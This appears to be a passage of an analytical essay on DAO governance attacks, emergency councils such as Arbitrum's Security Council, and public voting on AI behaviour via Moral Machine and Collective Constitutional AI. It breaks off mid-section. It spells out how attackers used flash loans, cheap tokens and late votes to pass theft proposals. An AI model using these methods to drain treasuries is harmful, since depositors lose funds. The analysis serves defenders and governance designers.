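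Beanstalk had a fast route for urgent repairs. A proposal could take effect at once if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, explain how the attacker met both conditions in April 2022:

1. The attacker submitted a proposal that pointed to an address with no program at it yet, so nobody could read the code. The description promised a donation to Ukraine.
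2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. On 17 April the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan.
4. The attacker used the loan to obtain about 80 per cent of the voting power. In the same transaction, the attacker published the missing program, voted for it, executed it and repaid the loan.

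Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

The 24-hour wait didn't help because it applied to the proposal and not to the votes. During the wait the attacker had few votes, so the proposal seemed to have no chance, and the wait was over by the time the attacker had a majority. Compound records how many votes each holder has before voting opens. This rules out flash loans, since a loan that ends within one transaction cannot supply votes days later. After the attack, Beanstalk put a multisig in charge of execution.

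### When an attack pays

Buying or borrowing votes to take an organisation's money is worthwhile when

p × A > C + F

Here p is the chance of success, A is the value of the assets the vote controls, C is the cost of the votes, and F is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the punishment).

C can be much lower than the price of the tokens. A buyer can resell them after the vote and loses only the trading fees and any fall in the price. A borrower pays interest but doesn't risk a fall in the price. An organisation can therefore be at risk even if a majority of its tokens would cost more than its treasury is worth.

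Two attacks in 2026 needed very little money. The first was at Term Finance, an Ethereum lending service that also ran vaults, which pooled customers' money for outside managers to invest. Depositors received shares in a vault, but to vote on its management they had to exchange those shares for a separate voting token, and almost nobody had. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) traces the attack on the vault that held ether. On 17 August the attacker deposited 0.5 ether, worth about $1,200 at the price on the day of the theft, and exchanged the shares for 0.485 voting tokens. This brought the total to only 0.535, so the attacker had about 91 per cent of the votes.

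To pass, a proposal needed more than half the votes cast and a turnout of at least 5 per cent, according to Anmol (2026) in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*. The program measured turnout as a share of the voting tokens in existence, so the attacker met the minimum alone. There was also no minimum token holding for making a proposal. The attacker's proposal copied the description that the vault's managers used for routine changes.

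Voting closed on 23 August, and the attacker executed the proposal 12 seconds later, as Sawinyh (2026) found in *Term Finance*. A delay of about seven days should have followed, but the proposal's first instruction set it to zero. The rest sent 2,842 ether to the attacker. Twenty-two minutes later a second wallet took another $1.68 million from five of Term's other vaults, using a stake worth perhaps a dollar in each. Those five proposals had no description beyond a title of three dots. The thefts came to about $8.5 million, roughly two-thirds of the money in Term's vaults, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

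The attacker held only 0.017 per cent of the vault's shares, and Sawinyh argues from this that the attacker never needed a majority. But the program counted voting tokens, not shares, which affects who could have stopped the attack. Sawinyh blames depositors and managers for not reading a proposal that was public for six days. However, the program fixed everyone's voting power when the attacker made the proposal, so depositors who noticed it the next day could not have acquired the votes to defeat it. They could have withdrawn their money, but BlockSec found that nobody could cancel the proposal.

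In September someone spent $20,199 on the governance token of Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into long-term maintenance earlier in the year. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) reports that the buyer used the tokens to pass a proposal entitled "AI Agent Takeover". The proposal gave the buyer control of Astroport and Drop, two financial services on Neutron. The vote followed an expedited procedure, and the buyer registered the tokens 12 minutes before voting closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). Neutron still counted these last-minute votes, as Beanstalk had.

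The two services held about $9.5 million. The attacker got away with only $1.8 million, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The operators of Neutron and a connected blockchain limited the loss by halting both networks.

The table shows the minimum chance of success that would have made each attack worth trying, ignoring any penalty. It also includes an attempted attack on Moonwell, another financial service, which The Block dates to March 2026.

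| Target | Cost of the votes (C) | Assets within reach (A) | Chance of success needed to break even (C ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Finance | $1,200 | $8.5 million | 1 in 7,000 |
| Moonwell | $1,800 | $1.08 million | 1 in 600 |
| Neutron | $20,200 | $9.5 million | 1 in 470 |

Even if the Neutron attacker had foreseen the halt and expected only $1.8 million, a chance of success of about 1 in 90 would have made the attack worthwhile. To deter an attacker with an even chance of taking $9.5 million, the expected penalty would have had to exceed $4.7 million. Term's attacker had paid for the attack with money from Tornado Cash, which hid its origin, and presumably expected a much smaller penalty.

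### Compound, July 2024

Compound was a harder target because it had an active membership and fixed voting power in advance. In 2024 a group led by a trader known as Humpy asked it for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, to put into an investment vault the group had set up. Members rejected the first two versions of the proposal, but the third passed in July.

Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 addresses. The group behind them had collected about 564,000 COMP through four exchanges over the previous four months. It had also borrowed 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. Members discussing the threat on Compound's forum suspected that the group had about 325,000, less than half the actual total.

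Of the 682,191 votes in favour, 563,591 (about 82 per cent) arrived in the last 34 minutes, the final one eight minutes before voting closed. Until then the proposal had fewer than 119,000 votes, well short of the 400,000 it needed. Pahari and colleagues think that many opponents did not bother to vote because the two earlier versions had failed. The public running total gave them no reason to change their minds. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

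The tokens behind the winning votes were worth about $33 million, more than the group had asked for. The inequality can still hold because the group could keep or resell its tokens. But it risked a loss, since news of a hostile takeover could have driven down the price of everything it held.

Compound had no veto at the time, so its members had to bargain. Within days Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a plan to pay part of Compound's income to people who lock up their COMP. Members later gave the community multisig a veto in response to this vote.

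A late vote also seems to have decided the takeover of Hifi Finance, a smaller lending service, in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*, the blockchain researcher Spreek reported that a last-minute ballot gave an attacker control of the organisation before about $1 million of collateral moved, and that the attacker later created 25 million new governance tokens. There had been warning signs when Feichtinger and colleagues examined Hifi in March 2024. About 2 per cent of its tokens took part in an average vote, and three addresses each held more tokens than all the members with registered votes combined.

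### Why so few people vote

Hifi was not unusual. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, holders voted with an average of 5 per cent of all tokens. Many DAOs require holders to assign their votes to an address, their own or somebody else's, before voting opens, and most never do. In six of the 26, at least one address held enough unassigned tokens to outvote everyone who had assigned theirs.

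It is reasonable for most holders not to vote, because voting on the blockchain costs a fee, reading the code takes skill, and a small holding almost never changes the result. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, has argued that small holders might rationally sell their votes cheaply because those votes have so little effect. A service called Paladin Lending let people rent votes without buying the tokens, but it had too few on offer for anyone to take over a DAO with rented votes alone.

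An attacker can test whether anyone is watching the votes before attempting a theft. Synthetify, a DAO on the Solana blockchain, had been inactive for months when someone bought enough tokens to make proposals and outvote its three largest holders. Over two months the buyer submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The buyer then hid code for a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition in October 2023.

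People had lost interest in both Synthetify and Neutron. When this happens, a project's governance token gets cheaper and its voters leave, but customers' deposits or treasury funds may stay where they are. C and the resistance to an attack both fall, while A may hardly change. A project that is winding down could move its remaining assets out of reach of a vote while it still has enough active members to approve the move.

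### The record of vetoes

Pahari and colleagues reviewed the 28 incidents at DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues had catalogued, and judged that different voting rules would have prevented 16 of them. In six of the 16, the attackers exploited bugs in the voting program, and in the other ten they acquired tokens. Five of those ten attacks failed. Pahari and colleagues found that in each of the five, a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to certify the result.

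At Venus, a lending service, most of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but a veto holder cancelled it. Yuan Finance also had a veto holder, who did not act, and the attack succeeded.

Ten cases are too few to measure how much a veto helps. The catalogue may also understate a veto's value, because it leaves out any attackers a veto deterred. Members can sometimes defend themselves without one, though, as they did at Indexed Finance, an investment service that had lost most of its users after a theft.

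In November 2023 an attacker bought Indexed Finance's token, proposed to take over its remaining funds, voted and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. One of the founders called for help, and members narrowly voted the proposal down. They then started a vote on making the funds permanently inaccessible to everyone, including themselves. The next day a second attacker bought more tokens and made a similar proposal, but it was too late to vote on the members' plan. The attacker could no longer expect to gain anything, because the members' plan would lock the funds before the new proposal could take effect. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to transactions, and the attacker dropped the proposal in return for about $10,000.

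Feichtinger and colleagues attribute this outcome partly to luck, since the first attacker had bought too few tokens. The members had kept their money by threatening to destroy it, which they could hardly do routinely. They later moved the funds to a multisig controlled by former contributors.

### Whether a buyer has won fairly

On one view, a buyer who follows the published rules has won fairly, because everyone who bought the token knew that votes were for sale. Investors also take over companies by buying shares, and the threat of a takeover can discipline bad managers. If a few insiders may cancel any result they call an attack, the members' vote is only advice. The Compound dispute is the best case for this view, because the group bought its tokens on exchanges, put its request to members three times and won the count.

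Company law is a poor precedent for taking the money, though. A majority of shareholders can choose the directors, but in most countries neither the majority nor its directors may simply transfer the company's assets to themselves. If a company pays its owners, holders of the same class of share receive the same amount per share. Feichtinger and colleagues make a similar distinction for DAOs. They don't count the dissolution of DigixDAO as an attack, because no group took what belonged to the others. Its members voted to dissolve it when its treasury was worth more than all its tokens, and each received a part of the treasury in proportion to their holding.

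By that test the attacks on Beanstalk, Term Finance and Neutron were thefts, even though the programs accepted the votes. The case for treating votes as a property right also assumes that the people who own votes bear the consequences. Beanstalk's attacker owned the votes for only one transaction, and the first attacker at Indexed Finance sold theirs before voting ended. At Term, most of the depositors who lost money had no votes, and the proposal's description was false.

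The Compound case is less clear. The group presented its plan as an investment that would benefit Compound, but the money would have gone to the group's own vault, and the group had concealed the size of its holding. The settlement passes the test more easily than the original proposal did, because anyone who locked up COMP could receive the same payments per token.

Insiders can also vote on payments to themselves. Protos' *Inside DeFi 007* reported a complaint by the Aave delegate Marc Zeller that three large addresses linked to Aave Labs, the company behind the service, had secured approval of the company's request for $51 million. Zeller's firm then left Aave. A rule against voting on payments to oneself would cover both outside buyers and founding companies, but it would be hard to enforce when anyone can spread tokens over anonymous addresses.

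### Comparing the defences

The table estimates how each of the main defences would have affected the four attacks.

| Defence | Beanstalk | Compound | Term Finance | Neutron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing votes before voting opens | Would have stopped it | Already in place | Already in place | Would have required an earlier purchase |
| 30-day holding period | Would have stopped it | Little effect, as buying began months earlier | A month's delay | A month's delay |
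| Extra time after a late surge | No help unless it covered emergency votes | Would probably have stopped it | No effect, as the attacker voted early | More time to respond |
| Higher quorum | No effect, as the attacker had 80 per cent of the votes | Effective only above 682,000 votes | Much higher cost | Higher cost |
| Veto | Useful only with a delay after the vote | Would probably have stopped it | Useful only if the proposal could not remove the delay | Useful only if someone was watching |

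Holding periods work best against borrowed votes. Wango and colleagues propose a graduated version that bases each member's votes on a weighted average of their past balances. With equal weights over 30 days, someone who bought 600,000 tokens yesterday would have 20,000 votes today. Curve, a currency exchange, gives more votes to members who lock up their tokens for longer, up to four years. These rules raise C because they expose an attacker to the risk that the price falls. They also leave newcomers with little say and strengthen long-standing holders, whose interests may no longer match everyone else's.

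Extending late votes is less burdensome. Three of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues surveyed, Angle, Origin and Frax, add two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Compound's proposal reached its quorum in the last 34 minutes, so this rule would have given opponents two days to find the fewer than 50,000 additional votes they needed. On the last day of voting, Lido, a service that lets holders of ether earn interest, accepts only votes against a proposal. An honest majority loses almost nothing under either rule. The other 44 DAOs had no such protection, although one of them, Illuvium, hides the running total until voting ends, so an early lead cannot make opponents complacent.

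A higher quorum makes an attack more expensive, but it also makes ordinary decisions harder to pass. If Term had applied its 5 per cent minimum to all the shares in the ether vault, an attacker would have needed about $350,000 instead of $1,200. That might have put off an opportunist, but an attacker could still have taken nearly $7 million. The quorum could also have paralysed the vault, because its managers regularly changed settings and depositors almost never voted.

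Organisations that can't meet a quorum may lower it. Abracadabra, which issued a digital currency that had lost most of its value, tried to shut down in 2026. White counted two wallets voting on the plan, in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*. It passed in October on the second attempt, after the quorum had dropped from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. By then 300 million tokens cost about $26,000, according to Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*. Many people could have afforded to buy the whole quorum at that price.

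Vetoes can stop a patient, well-funded attacker, which the other defences mostly cannot. They only work if there is a delay after the vote and someone reads every proposal, including those on neglected projects. The rules must also stop a proposal from disabling the veto or delay meant to check it. Term's seven-day delay was useless because a proposal could switch it off and proceed in the same transaction. Sawinyh suggests that any change to a delay should have to wait out the existing delay, which would have given Term's customers a week to withdraw.

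A DAO can also reduce what an attacker can win. It can cap how much one proposal may spend, so that emptying the treasury takes many votes and many weeks. Nouns, a DAO that funds art and other projects, let a dissenting minority split off with its proportional share of the treasury, which leaves a hostile majority with little more than its own money. Splitting works for a treasury that members can divide, but less well for a lending service, where a vote also controls the deposits of customers who hold no tokens.

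## Emergency powers over automatic systems: The DAO, Cosmos and Arbitrum

Vetoes, execution delays and holding periods have to work before a transaction takes effect. Once a thief has the money, it comes back only if the thief returns it or the people who run the blockchain override the record. Ethereum's users overrode the record in 2016. Some newer networks leave the job to an emergency council, a small elected or appointed group that can act without waiting for a vote of the members.

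### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an early investment fund on Ethereum, named after the general term "decentralised autonomous organisation". In April and May 2016 it sold tokens for about 11.5 million ether, nearly 14 per cent of all ether then in existence. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund, and the fund's program would pay the winners.

Holders who disagreed with the rest could leave with their share. The program paid out the share before reducing the holder's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this order with a second program that requested the same payment again before the first request had finished. Someone entitled to 100 ether who made the request 20 times would receive 2,000. The attacker took about a third of the fund, 3.6 million ether worth around $50 million. Programmers had described this kind of flaw earlier in the month and proposed fixes by 14 June, but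 the holders had not yet approved them.

The attacker could not spend the ether immediately, because The DAO's rules held money withdrawn in this way for 28 days. Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organised volunteers to move other funds before someone else took them. Ethereum's developers first planned to have the network's operators refuse transactions from the attacker's account, but dropped this plan when researchers found that it would let anyone clog the network cheaply.

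The developers then proposed a hard fork, a change of rules that old software cannot follow. The new software would move The DAO's ether to a recovery address, where token holders could collect it. In a mid-July poll weighted by ether, 87 per cent of the vote was for the change. But the votes represented only about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence, and roughly a quarter of the support came from one address.

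The poll was not binding. Each operator chose which software to run, although the most popular version adopted the change unless the operator opted out. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. The operators who refused kept the old ledger, on which the attacker still owned the ether, and it became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. People who had held ether before the split now had the same amount on both ledgers.

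### Whether code should be final

Opponents of the fork could point to The DAO's own terms, which stated that the code took precedence over any description of it. Members had accepted the code, and the attacker had done only what it allowed, so some people called the attack unethical but valid. Opponents also worried that if users reversed one transaction because they disapproved of it, a government or a large investor could ask them to reverse another. They also objected that The DAO was getting special treatment because so many people had money in it.

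Supporters of the fork replied that members had agreed to join an investment fund, and that two steps in the wrong order did not make a theft legitimate. The Arkansas court had reasoned similarly when it refused to let a typing error repeal every law in the state. The 28-day hold strengthened the supporters' case because it had kept the attacker from passing the ether on, so the fork took nothing from anyone who had accepted it in good faith. It also helped their case that objectors could stay on the old ledger and keep their coins.

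The supporters won, and it is hard to see how code could have been final in the sense their opponents wanted, because a blockchain's record depends on the software its operators run, and they can always agree to run something else. The law firm briefing *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (Travers Smith, 2026) points out that the version with the forced transfer is still called Ethereum, while Ethereum Classic has never had a comparable following. The larger following does not quite settle the argument, because the forked version also had the name and most of the developers.

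The DAO reversal did not lead to the run of reversals that some had feared. In November 2017 a bug locked more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and Ethereum's users did not change the ledger to release it. This reassures people who want a stable record, but it also supports the complaint that The DAO's investors received special treatment.

### The Cosmos Hub halt

Far fewer people overrode the record in September 2026. After the attacker with the cheaply bought votes took control of two services on Neutron, part of the proceeds reached Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain whose currency is ATOM. Its validators, who run the network, stopped it for about 24 hours. During the halt, they moved about 1.73 million ATOM from the attacker's wallet to one controlled jointly by a group of companies that operate validators, according to White.

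The halt needed no special authority, because a blockchain of this type halts when validators with more than a third of the voting power stop taking part, and nobody can force a company to keep its computers running. Moving the ATOM is harder to justify. Validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power had to accept a transfer that the wallet's owner had not signed. White describes coordination among the validators, not a vote of ATOM holders.

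The best argument for the validators' authority is that ATOM holders chose them. Holders give a validator voting power by assigning coins to it, and they can switch validators if they dislike what it does. But they mostly choose a validator to process transactions reliably and earn them a return, which is a weak mandate for confiscating property. The attacker had also won control under Neutron's published rules, so the validators of one network were overruling the effects of a vote on another.

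Few people would want the attacker to keep the money, and a full vote would probably have come too late to stop the attacker from moving it. But the validators' action left the ATOM with private companies. A rule adopted beforehand could have settled who could hold such funds and for how long, and who would decide where they went next.

### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum has such rules, at least in part. It is a network built on Ethereum that handles transactions more cheaply, and programs on Ethereum connect the two. Holders of its governance token, ARB, elect a 12-person Security Council, half of the members at a time. If nine members agree, the council can replace Arbitrum's main programs without delay.

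The council used this power after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The theft affected wallets on ten blockchains, as Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*, reported. Some of the money was on Arbitrum, in a wallet to which only the thieves had the private key, the secret code needed to approve a payment. The council got around the key in four steps:

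1. Nine of the 12 members approved the operation, according to Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.
2. They temporarily changed the Inbox, a program on Ethereum that passes instructions to Arbitrum, so that it could send an instruction as though it came from the thieves' wallet.
3. This instruction moved 8,425.997 ether and 74,559,805.2 ARB to a holding address.
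4. They restored the original Inbox.

The freeze took place at 8.08 a.m. on 30 October, Hong Kong time, which was the evening of 29 October in New York. The assets were worth about $31 million at the prices listed in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026).

### Seven weeks to release the money

The council left the next decision to ARB holders. On 5 November, Binance asked them to send it the assets to help cover the cost of reimbursing its customers. Changing Arbitrum's core programs requires what the organisation calls a constitutional proposal, and the release needs one because it means altering the Inbox again. Compound and the other sponsors of an earlier release proposal listed the stages of that process.

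| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 |
| Non-binding poll | 7 |
| Wait before voting opens | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14, or up to 16 if the quorum is reached in the last two days |
| Execution delay on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Confirmation of the result on Ethereum | At least 7 |
| Execution delay on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | About 49 |

Binance gave the same estimate of 49 days, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). A constitutional proposal also needs a quorum of half the ARB that holders have delegated for voting, though the quorum cannot be lower than 150 million ARB or higher than 450 million.

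On 2 December the votes in favour passed the 150 million required. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported a latest count of 160.6 million, with voting due to close on 4 December. At least 18 more days must pass after the vote, so Binance cannot receive anything before about 22 December. In the meantime the price of ether has fallen, cutting the value of the frozen ether from about $19 million to $13 million. Binance could not sell the ether while it was frozen, though it might not have sold it anyway.

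A long delay makes sense for a permanent change to the network's rules because it gives users time to leave. It is harder to justify for returning a known sum to a known owner. The first freeze of 2026 showed that rival claimants might come forward, but a shorter procedure for releasing frozen funds could still give them time to do so.

### The Kelp freeze

On 18 April 2026 attackers sent a false message to Kelp DAO, a service that issues a token called rsETH as a claim on deposited ether. Kelp's system, which needed only one verifier to confirm such messages, released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, with no deposited ether to back them. The attackers used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from Aave and other lending services, according to Travers Smith.

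Three days later, Arbitrum's council moved 30,766 of the stolen ether, worth about $71 million, to a holding address. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), which the council posted on Arbitrum's forum, describes how it changed the Inbox, moved the money and restored the Inbox in a single transaction, so that either all the steps would take effect or none would. Griff Green, a council member who had organised the rescue at The DAO ten years earlier, said the decision had followed "countless hours of debates". The council repeated the operation in October, this time within about a day of the theft.

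Aave Labs, Kelp and three other companies proposed giving the April money to a relief fund for people who had lost money. But lawyers for people who had won damages against North Korea in American courts argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft, so their clients could claim the proceeds. One of the lawyers, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told Arbitrum DAO's members on the forum that the creditors had served a restraining notice on the DAO with a federal court's permission. A member replied in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion that a thief does not become the owner of stolen goods, so the ether had never belonged to North Korea.

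In early May, 91 per cent of votes in the non-binding poll supported the relief fund, although a court order of 1 May barred the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). The court then allowed a binding vote to send the ether to a company, Aave LLC. The sponsors rewrote their plan to match, as Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP* explained. Aave LLC would have to hold the money until the court decided who should get it.

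The slow procedure allowed some checking. One forum member compared the new proposal's text with its code and found that the code would transfer 0.05 ether (about $115) less than the text stated. The member still wanted an explanation in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion, because even a small mismatch could matter in a legal dispute.

### Self-executing in name only?

In a comment on the council's April report, Robby Greenfield said he thought the freeze was right but found the power behind it alarming. The temporary function could impersonate any address, and nine council members can add it again at any time. They could also reverse a payment that ARB holders had approved, or replace the program that counts the votes. If so, critics can argue that Arbitrum's votes aren't really self-executing, because they take effect only when the council allows it.

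This goes a little too far, because Arbitrum's votes don't need the council's approval, although the council could cancel them. But the council's power is much wider than an ordinary veto like the one at ENS, because it can also act after a decision has taken effect and on matters that nobody has voted on.

Defenders of the council point out that it has frozen money but not spent it. Both times, it let ARB holders choose the recipient. The software does not require this restraint. The instruction that sent Kelp's stolen ether to a holding address could instead have sent it to the victims, or to the council's own members.

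Elections give token holders some control over the council. Only six seats are open at a time and an emergency action needs nine members, so someone buying votes would have to win two elections to force one through. But four members can block an action, so winning a single election could be enough to disable the council. Whoever can buy a majority for an ordinary proposal can also buy seats, though more slowly and with more chance that others will notice.

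The council also publishes reports on its actions. It gave some reasons for the Kelp freeze, including information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. Several people on the forum also asked for a published policy on which conditions justify a freeze, who may request one, and how soon a vote must follow. Reasons are most useful if someone can test them against a standard, as Swiss courts could after councils were required to justify refusing citizenship.

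The later vote is weaker approval than it seems, because it settles where the money goes, not whether the council should have taken it. If the vote fails, the money stays frozen. Travers Smith warns that investigators could trace stolen assets to an innocent person's address by mistake. Under the same procedure, that person would need at least 150 million ARB in favour, worth about $23 million in early November, to recover even a few thousand dollars. Most people, unlike Binance, could not attract that much support.

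One remedy is to let a freeze lapse unless members confirm it by a deadline, as decrees of the Athenian Council lapsed after a year. But if too few people voted, a thief would get the money back. A panel that could hear from the owner and release money frozen by mistake would avoid this problem, although it would be another small group with power over the program.

### What speed is worth

The case for a council is strongest for repairs. In October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, warned the council of a software flaw at 12.23 p.m., and the repair was complete by 2.30 p.m., according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A constitutional vote would have taken seven weeks and exposed the flaw to attackers on the first day.

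The council has also used its emergency power to help keep votes self-executing. In May 2026 it fixed a flaw in the Ethereum program that delays members' decisions before they take effect, as it reported in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The flaw concerned the permission that lets the link from Arbitrum submit decisions to that program. Without this permission, approved decisions would presumably have had no way to take effect. The council finished the repair less than three days after the first warning.

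Greenfield compared Arbitrum with Aave, where members could not change the lending rules fast enough after the Kelp theft and about $8 billion was exposed to possible forced sales. He did not conclude that either approach was wrong. He thought quick powers suit emergencies but need a defined scope, an expiry date and openness about how the council makes decisions.

Attackers can also target a council. On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million in 12 minutes from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. They had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own to win trust. Travers Smith explains that they obtained the equivalent of a signed blank cheque from Drift's Security Council, whose decisions took effect without delay. They then made Drift accept a worthless token as collateral, removed the withdrawal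 limits and withdrew real assets against the token.

Arbitrum's council froze about $102 million in its two 2026 operations combined, and Drift lost nearly three times that amount through its own council. Three incidents are too few to tell whether such councils do more good than harm. But the Drift attack suggests that a council's powers should be separated and given different safeguards. A council could stop a program or freeze money immediately, while a decision to change what counts as collateral or lift a withdrawal limit could take effect after a day or two.

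### Whether courts can compel a council

An English court has ordered a company to override a program. In 2022, thieves took about $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and some of the money ended up in Oasis, a financial application. In 2023, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained a High Court order requiring the company behind Oasis to recover that money. The company did so through a known weakness in the code, without the holder's private key. The law firm Travers Smith notes that this ability was apparently not part of the design.

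Control also mattered in *Tulip Trading v Van der Laan* (2023). The claimant wanted Bitcoin's developers to help it regain access to coins. It argued that their control of the software gave them a legal duty to owners. The Court of Appeal decided only that the argument was serious enough to go to trial. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, thinks liability depends on how much control someone actually has, whatever an organisation calls itself.

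By that test, Arbitrum's council looks easier to compel than Bitcoin's developers. It was deliberately given its power, its members are publicly known, and it has used the power twice on stolen money. A claimant would still need orders binding nine people, which could be difficult to get if they lived in several countries. A court might also hesitate to make elected members change software that other people's money depends on.

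So far courts have influenced what happens after a freeze. The New York order and an Abu Dhabi order that Binance obtained in November both came after the council had acted. Binance's order covers assets worth up to $6.5 billion, and the court told 18 firms, including the digital currency issuer Circle, to keep stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). Under Binance's proposal to Arbitrum, the transfer would stop if a court forbade it. Binance companies also promised to cover, without limit, the legal costs and losses of the council's members and two Arbitrum organisations.

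The threat of legal action also affected voters. When the non-binding poll backed the relief fund, Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* predicted a clash with the American courts over who owned the ether. One delegate wrote in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion that they had abstained from that poll because of the legal risk. The court later ruled that voting on the transfer to Aave LLC, or carrying it out, would not breach the restraining notice, and the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* statement then encouraged members to proceed. The program would have counted their votes regardless of the ruling, but the judge had in effect decided which proposal they could safely support.

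A council that can freeze a thief's money can expect requests to freeze the money of debtors, tax evaders and people under sanctions, some of them backed by court orders. Members who want to limit this could program the software to let the council hold assets for 60 days but never choose who receives them. A judge could still order the council to hold assets, but could not make nine people send them to someone if the software no longer allowed it.

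## Public votes that set how an AI system behaves

The votes at Compound and Arbitrum decide what a program does with money. Researchers and AI companies have also asked the public how an AI system should behave, for example whom a driverless car should spare in a crash or what a chatbot should write about politics. Someone else then has to turn the voters' answers into a form that a system can learn from, and what it learns may differ from what the voters meant.

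### A simulated vote on every dilemma

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a program that settles an ethical dilemma by predicting how people would vote on it. It was a proof of concept, built years before chatbots came into wide use. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people made 18 million choices. The system has four steps:

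1. Each visitor compares pairs of outcomes, 13 in a session. The program describes an outcome by 23 features, such as whether the pedestrians are crossing legally and how many of them are children, athletes or dogs.
2. From a person's choices, the program estimates how much weight that person gives each feature. The weights add up to a score for any outcome, including ones the person never saw.
3. The program averages everyone's weights, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million separate models.
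4. When a new dilemma comes up, the program scores the possible outcomes with the average weights and chooses the highest.

Suppose a car can spare either three adults or two children, and the program has learned the weights of three voters.

| | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for sparing three adults | Score for sparing two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
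| Voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The car spares the children, although two of the three voters would have spared the adults. An average reflects how strongly people feel, so one voter with an extreme weight can outvote two moderate ones.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved two guarantees about the final step. First, if the average weights describe the population, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so the designers do not have to choose between them. Second, removing a losing option never changes the winner under two rules, one that awards points by rank and one that counts head-to-head wins.

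Both guarantees start from the averaged weights, so they do not rule out the result in the table. To find out how often averaging changes the outcome, the researchers compared the program's choice with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But both were simulated, and nobody knows what the real 1.3 million people would have chosen. In a separate test with invented voters, 30 comparisons per person were enough to find the right winner 84 per cent of the time, but Moral Machine's visitors had made about 14 each.

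Averaging also tends to give minorities too little influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and Heidari (2023) analysed a population of two groups that disagree. Even when everyone answers honestly, the smaller group wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. Voters can also change the result by exaggerating. If Voter 1 had claimed a weight of −2 per child, the average would have dropped to 1 and the car would have spared the adults. Feffer and Heidari found that when both groups answer strategically, either their answers never settle or the majority wins every dispute. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the method to more voting rules but left resistance to manipulation as an open problem.

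The approach seems better suited to smaller questions with better-informed voters. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, on how to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models then predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

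### Collective Constitutional AI

A chatbot can reply in countless ways, too many for people to score each one. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public for general principles instead. Anthropic was already training its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, a model compares two possible responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the system learns to produce more responses like it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

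The participants were 1,002 American adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation.

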